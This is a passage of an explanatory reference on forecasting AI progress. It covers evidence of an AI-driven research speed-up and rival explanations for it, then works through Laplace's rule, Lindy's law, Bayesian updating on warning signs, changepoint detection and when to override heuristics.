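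The first three leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. They also assume no bottleneck appears, which could make the dates too early. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident.

The full model's date needs the most caution. Fewer than one in 25 of its runs reached a 1.7-fold speed-up, and those runs combine unusual settings. They are the best guide to the future only if the model's structure is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast dates moved later because the remaining runs sped up less steeply.

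The size of the failure also depends on METR's number. If Anthropic's true pace is only 1.3 times the old one and 80% of the extra comes from AI, the speed-up from AI is a factor of 1.24. That would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, and thought people who were surprised had given too little weight to what the companies had been saying for months.

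### Other explanations for the speed-up

A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already found. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out in spring 2026 that Anthropic had lagged on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. But the record across all companies also rose faster, at about 24 points a year between January and November 2026, compared with 15.5 before. Catching up can't easily explain that, though a rate measured up to a newly set record tends to look high.

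The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which METR listed among the reasons it might be overstating the change. If Anthropic's normal rate is 25% higher than its rate before October 2025, the speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published in Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reported other interpretations of the change. It could be a one-time jump, or companies could have moved more of their training compute into reinforcement learning. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but companies could have made this shift without adding compute. The gain from it would end, though, because a company can make the same shift only once.

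Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The evidence against this comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9.

Hanson also mentions Goodhart's law, which is a real worry because Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks that a computer can check. Todd still thought Anthropic's index was the better one to watch for feedback, because it seems to contain more programming and agent work than Epoch's, which depends more on maths at the top end. Both can be right if the acceleration is narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms and other easily checked work while most of the economy gains little. METR also gave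 reasons it might be understating the change, including that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### What would separate these readings?

The next year of scores should settle part of the question. If the index used to rise by 14 points a year, the readings imply quite different gains by November 2027:

| Reading | Gain in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| One-time jump, then the old rate | 14 points |
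| AI keeps progress 1.7 times as fast | 24 points |
| AI's speed-up keeps growing as it did from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November | 31 points |

The second and third readings will be hard to tell apart in the first six months, when they differ by less than two points. Even a gain of 31 points would not prove that the loop sustains itself, since companies are also adding computers and spending more on agents. To test that, a forecaster would have to compare progress with research effort instead of with time. If algorithms improve faster while staff, computing power and spending on agents stay level, the loop is sustaining itself.

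Companies rarely hold all of these constant, but they could run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, or using AI agents for the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the number of agents adds little until the team also gets more chips, computing power has become the bottleneck.

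## How much should a heuristic's past success count?

Until next year's scores arrive, a forecaster has to weigh the record of AI progress against signs that the causes of that progress have changed. Probability theory can put both on the same scale. In the simplest case, we know only the record's length.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose a trend has held for n years in a row, and has some fixed but unknown chance p of holding in any given year. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of n good years in a row is the average of pⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 good years in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a trend which has held for n years will hold for one more:

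(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out two centuries ago. It gives 90% after eight years and 99% after 98.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902, English translation) applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to span 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise, though critics still ridiculed the calculation. He also noted that if someone throws a different coin each time, the earlier throws are no help in predicting the next one.

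### Lindy's law

The same reasoning gives (n + 1)/(n + s + 1) as the chance that the trend holds for s more years. If we count in days instead of years, the added 1 hardly matters, and the chance that something of age t lasts at least s longer is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a book that has been in print for forty years has an even chance of staying in print for another forty. The rule is called Lindy's law, after a delicatessen where customers discussed how long comedians' careers would last.

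*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect doesn't require things to get sturdier with age. Suppose something has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of ending in every period, but we don't know the rate. Each period it survives makes high rates less likely, so our estimate of the rate falls even though the rate itself stays the same. If every rate from zero up to some maximum seemed equally likely at first, the estimate approaches 1/t, which gives the formula above. A trend's long record is then evidence that it was durable all along.

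The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the formula by a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its life. There was then a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of that life, in which case the wall would stand for another 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he calculated 95% intervals for how much longer each of the 44 plays then running in New York would stay open, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 closed within their intervals. But the top of such an interval is about 1,500 times its bottom, so a play was unlikely to close outside it.

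### Lindy's law and AI

In 2026 Scott Alexander applied the law to AI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He recommended it only for people who think they can't model the causes of AI progress. If the current era of scaling began in 2019, it had lasted seven years, so the chance that it would end within another two was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on when the clock starts. Alexander himself wrote that a mysterious trend's median remaining life should equal the time since its last change. Progress seems to have sped up around April 2024, and METR found signs of another speed-up at Anthropic from October 2025. As of December 2026, the law gives these chances:

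| Start of the present trend | Age | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as Alexander counted | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024 | 2.7 years | 43% |
| October 2025 | 1.2 years | 63% |

The formula covers changes in either direction, so none of these figures is the chance of a plateau. The last two changes were probably both speed-ups.

Lindy's law also sets the median remaining life, not the mean, which is infinite under t/(t + s) because of the small chance of an extremely long life. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, and elsewhere calls this the median. Ord points out that the two can't both hold. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the chance of lasting s more years is (t/(t + s))², and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% under t/(t + s).

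### When the age tells you little

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks people use Gott's formula far too freely. He accepts, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), that roughly half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives. But once we know a particular dog is twelve, we should judge its prospects by how long dogs live, and the argument about random moments no longer applies.

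In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its current age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and said his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

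Caves concluded that Gott's rule is a reasonable guide only when nobody can identify a time scale for the thing in question. His other example was the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that in 2008 had gone 99 years without winning the championship (they won in 2016). Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without winning, but the chance would be 3.5% if all 30 teams were equally likely to win each season.

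Ord adds that the Lindy estimate is balanced even where it is useless. If we guessed every year that each person's remaining life would equal their present age, half our guesses would be too high and half too low. But we would expect babies to die within months and 80-year-olds to live to 160. Lindy's law fails for people because their risk of death rises exponentially in later life. The law can still roughly hold when risk rises more slowly, provided we are unsure how large the risk is.

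AI progress has some identifiable time scales, such as how long companies can keep multiplying their spending. If each doubling of ability costs three times as much as the last, and the risk of running out of money rises in proportion to the cost, that risk grows exponentially and a long record becomes less reassuring. The trend's age adds little to the forecasts of people who model these causes. Alexander reports that they expect the present rate of scaling to be sustainable for a few more years.

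### Adding signs of change

Caves also thought that watching how something develops usually helps more than refining the estimate we started with. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two:

odds of a break after seeing a sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if a break is coming than if it isn't. A sign that appears before 70% of breaks and in 20% of other years has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year, which Laplace's rule gives after eight years without a change. In 100 years, 10 come just before a break, and 7 of those show the sign. The sign also appears in 18 of the other 90 years. When the sign appears, the chance of a break is therefore 7 in 25, or 28%.

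If three independent signs of this strength appear, the odds of a break rise from 1:9 to about 43:9, a chance of 83%. If three newspapers report one sign from the same source, their reports count as one sign and the chance is still 28%. When a forecaster looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the chance of a break falls from 10% to 4%. If two of three signs are present and the third is absent, the chance is 34%, so someone who counts only the signs that appeared will be far too sure of a break.

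Under Laplace's rule, n good years give odds of n + 1 to 1 that the next year will be good, so each further year adds only one to the odds. In this calculation, each independent sign divides those odds by 3.5. Two signs outweigh a record of eight years, four outweigh fifty years, and six outweigh a thousand. Long records are still hard to overturn in practice, because six really independent signs are rare.

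### Which signs deserve weight

A sign that a trend will break is strong if it rarely appears when the trend continues. A change in what drives the trend can be a strong sign if the forecaster knows that the trend depends on it. The fall in American house prices in 2006, for example, was a strong sign that mortgage defaults would rise.

The likelihood ratio of a sign depends on which break in a trend it is supposed to predict. The late-2024 reports of disappointing pre-training were also about a driver of AI progress. But companies would have had the same disappointments whether or not reasoning models were about to take over as the driver, so the reports were weak evidence about AI progress as a whole.

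A calculable limit is useful because it can give a latest date for a trend to end, as it did for the project whose costs tripled with each doubling. But the limit may apply only to the present technology, as the limit on propellers did, so a forecaster also has to ask whether a replacement is close to working.

Agreement between two measures is useful evidence if either could have been wrong without the other. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index overlap too much for their agreement to count as two full pieces of evidence. A shift in both benchmark scores and the amount of work customers hand over to AI would be better evidence, because faulty test questions can't cause both.

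A statistical test's false-alarm rate limits how strong the evidence from a positive result can be. The test Ho and colleagues ran on their capability scores has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6, so a positive result can raise a 10% chance to no more than 23%.

### How far back to look

Forecasters who suspect a break have to decide which data to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that it can be best to include data from before the break. The older data bias the estimate but also reduce its variance.

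Suppose a technology's yearly growth varies randomly by about 10 percentage points around its true rate, and the true rate may have changed four years ago. A forecaster could estimate it from the last four years, from the last eight, or by averaging those two estimates. These are the typical errors in the estimated rate, in points:

| Change in the true rate | Last four years | Last eight years | Average of the two |
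|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 points | 5.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 20 points | 5.0 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

If the trend hasn't changed, a forecaster who drops the old data makes errors about 40% larger than necessary (5.0 instead of 3.5). The average adds much less error in that case and protects fairly well against a moderate break. Economists often average over many windows because doing so doesn't require knowing when the break happened.

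### Correcting for the latest miss

Another method keeps the old model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied this method, which they call intercept correction. Lucas had noticed that the makers of large economic models did much the same, adjusting the constants after a run of forecast errors.

In the invented series from the start of this reference, a quantity went 1, 2, 4, 8 and then jumped to 48 when the old trend implied 16. The old trend implies 32 for the next year, but a forecaster who corrects for the threefold miss predicts 96. That prediction is exactly right if the level jumped, and somewhat high if the slope changed, since the table gives 72 in that case. If the 48 was a measurement error, 32 was right and the corrected forecast is three times too high.

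Intercept correction adjusts each forecast by the latest miss, as if every miss reflected a lasting change. In a stable regime, these adjustments are unnecessary and make the forecasts less accurate. If the yearly errors are independent and of typical size σ, the corrected forecast's error combines last year's error with next year's, so its typical size is √2 × σ, or 41% larger than without the correction. The correction improves accuracy when the level has shifted by more than σ. Averaging the last four misses instead of using only the latest reduces the added error in a stable regime from 41% to 12%, but the forecast then takes four years to adjust fully to a shift.

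### Online changepoint detection

A forecaster can also keep several models and give each a weight equal to its probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, worked out how to do this for every possible date of the last change. They track the run length, which is the time since that change, and update its probabilities with each new value:

1. Set aside a share H of the total probability for the possibility that the trend has just changed. In the simplest version H is 1/λ, where λ is the average run length the forecaster expects.
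2. For each possible run length, predict the next value using only the data since that run began. A brand-new run has no data, so its prediction covers a wide range.
3. When the value arrives, multiply the probability of each run length by how likely that run made the value.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
5. Update each run's estimates, and forecast the next value with the weighted average of all the predictions.

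In an invented example with H at 10%, an old trend has held for many years before two surprising values appear. Each value fits a brand-new trend 3.5 times as well as the old trend. The second value fits a trend that began a year earlier six times as well as the old trend, because predictions from that trend already take the first surprise into account.

| | Old trend | Trend that began with the first surprise | Trend that began with the second |
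|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first surprise | 90% | 10% | – |
| After it | 72% | 28% | – |
| Before the second surprise | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| After it | 26% | 60% | 14% |

After one surprise, the probability of a change is 28%, as in the example with Bayes' rule. After two, the old trend has lost most of its probability. If the second value had instead fitted the old trend four times as well as it fitted the other explanations, the old trend's probability would have recovered to 88%.

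Adams and MacKay ran the method on measurements of rock from a well, on daily share prices from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of British mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero roughly where the average visibly shifted. On the charts of share prices and disasters, they marked events such as the 1973 oil embargo and an 1887 safety law. These are demonstrations, and Adams and MacKay did not measure how often the method reports a change that never happened.

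If the method's assumptions hold, a forecaster who announces a break only when its probability passes 50% will be wrong at most half the time. One who waits for 90% will be wrong at most one time in ten but will usually announce the break later. The method assumes that values within a run vary independently. Technology costs don't, so the method would produce more false alarms on them. The forecaster also has to choose H. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the old trend in the example would keep 80% of the probability after both surprises.

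### Rules that almost always work

Whether a 28% chance of a break justifies acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes people who ignore this. In one example, a security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night that always turn out to be the wind, and eventually he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" painted on it would be right just as often.

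In another of the stories, a queen asks experts to warn her if a volcano is about to erupt. The chance of an eruption is one in 1,000 each year. Honest experts sometimes raise a false alarm, and she punishes them. Others always say the volcano is safe, and over the centuries they take over the profession. After 500 years it erupts, and nobody has warned her. Experts who always say the volcano is safe have a 61% chance of being right for 500 years in a row.

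Alexander worries most about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that the volcano is safe may ask several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. That increase would be justified if the experts' agreement were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. If they are only repeating the rule, their agreement adds no evidence, as with the three newspapers that shared one source.

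Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that most of these people are doing what their employers want. The guard is there mainly so that thieves and the insurance company know the shop has one, and unlike a rock, he would get up if he heard someone smashing things. The queen's experts never warned her because she punished warnings. Mowshowitz suggests that she reward justified warnings even when no eruption follows, become suspicious if too many years pass without a warning, and sometimes fake a sign to see whether anyone reports it.

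Mowshowitz also doubts that many real heuristics are right 99.9% of the time. One of Alexander's characters attacks every strange-sounding idea and is wrong about a single Covid treatment. To be right 99.9% of the time, she would need 999 correct attacks for that one mistake, which would take about ten years at two columns a week. Mowshowitz isn't sure she would reach even 90% on ideas like Covid treatments.

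Another character predicts that no new invention will ever change anything, and Alexander calls him the best forecaster by Brier score. Mowshowitz expects the first real surprise to ruin that score. He would be right about a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to something that happened, but the Brier score penalizes this much less. If one invention in 1,000 succeeds, it would hardly distinguish someone who always says 0%, and averages 0.001, from someone who always gives the correct 0.1%, and averages 0.000999.

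### When to override such a rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the exception happens. It is worth taking if the chance of the exception is greater than C/L. For a rule that is right 99.9% of the time, the table gives the likelihood ratio that a warning sign needs before it justifies overriding the rule:

| Loss compared with the cost of the precaution | Chance needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
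|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 111 |
| 100 times | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Against a one-in-1,000 risk, a precaution just breaks even without any warning sign if the harm it prevents is 1,000 times its burden. If the harm is 10,000 times the burden, the precaution is worth taking even when the evidence is somewhat reassuring. If each of the guard's checks takes five minutes and one noise in 1,000 is a robber, he spends about 83 hours checking for each robber he finds. That might be a poor use of a busy employee's time, but the guard would otherwise be doing a crossword.

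How often a heuristic is used also matters. A former lifeguard commented on Mowshowitz's post that he had checked the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and that someone was drowning on roughly one check in 100,000. A lifeguard who always assumed that nobody was drowning would be right 99.999% of the time. If he checked every 20 seconds, he would miss a drowning swimmer about once every 70 eight-hour days.

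Warnings can do more harm than good if too many are false alarms. Alexander's essay includes a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes, and Mowshowitz defends him. If a hurricane follows only 2% of other forecasters' warnings, keeping the ships in port is worthwhile only if a hurricane would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. If a hurricane follows 20% of the warnings, it would only have to do more than five times as much harm. Mowshowitz guesses that the town was in the 2% case and did well to ignore the warnings. He makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or unsafe AI, because the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of it may justify a costly precaution.

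### Which reference class?

Every calculation so far has needed a base rate, and people who accept the same mathematics still disagree about where to get it. Mowshowitz notes that a rock with "perpetual-motion machines don't work" written on it would always be right. A rock with "strange-sounding ideas are wrong" written on it would be right less often, and how much less would depend on which ideas its owner finds strange.

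Lindy's law has the same problem. Ord points out that it can hold for a mixed group without holding for any of the kinds within it. The atoms of any one radioactive isotope decay at a constant rate, so an old atom is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. In a mixture of isotopes, the oldest surviving atoms are mostly from the longer-lived isotopes, so age is a good guide to remaining life. Whether a trend's age is informative therefore depends partly on how much we already know about what kind of trend it is.

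For the chance that the AI trend will change in the coming year, earlier parts of this reference offer several base rates. The table combines each with signs that have a likelihood ratio of 3.5:

| Base rate | Chance per year | After one sign | After three independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, robust jumps in AI Impacts' 38 trends | 0.1% | 0.35% | 4% |
| Sempere's estimate for technologies that have a big discontinuity | 1% | 3% | 30% |
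| Laplace's rule, eight years without a change | 10% | 28% | 83% |
| Laplace's rule, eight years with one change | 20% | 47% | 91% |

The last row uses the general form of Laplace's rule, which gives the chance of a change in the next year as (c + 1)/(n + 2) after c changes in n years. This row applies to AI since 2019 if the 2024 speed-up was real.

Part of the disagreement in this table comes from different definitions of a change. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least a century of earlier progress. A doubling of the pace, like the one in 2024, would not qualify, so 0.1% is the wrong base rate for another such doubling.

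People also disagree about which cases resemble AI. Those who expect progress to stall tend to mention the AI winters and driverless cars, while those who expect it to continue mention solar power and Moore's law. Both sides already know how these cases turned out, so they can easily pick the ones that support their conclusion. Frank Jackson's test is a less arbitrary way to choose. Under it, the AI winters are a good comparison if today's methods also fail to improve with more computing power, but not if that condition has changed. Experts can help with this choice even when they only repeat a rule. Mowshowitz points out that when a rule is right 90% of the time, their agreement at least confirms that the case belongs to the class the rule covers.

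A forecaster who can't settle on one reference class can work out the decision under each. If a precaution costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of a change exceeds 5%. After three independent signs, every base rate in the table except the lowest justifies the precaution, so choosing among the others doesn't affect the decision. After one sign, only the two base rates from Laplace's rule justify it.
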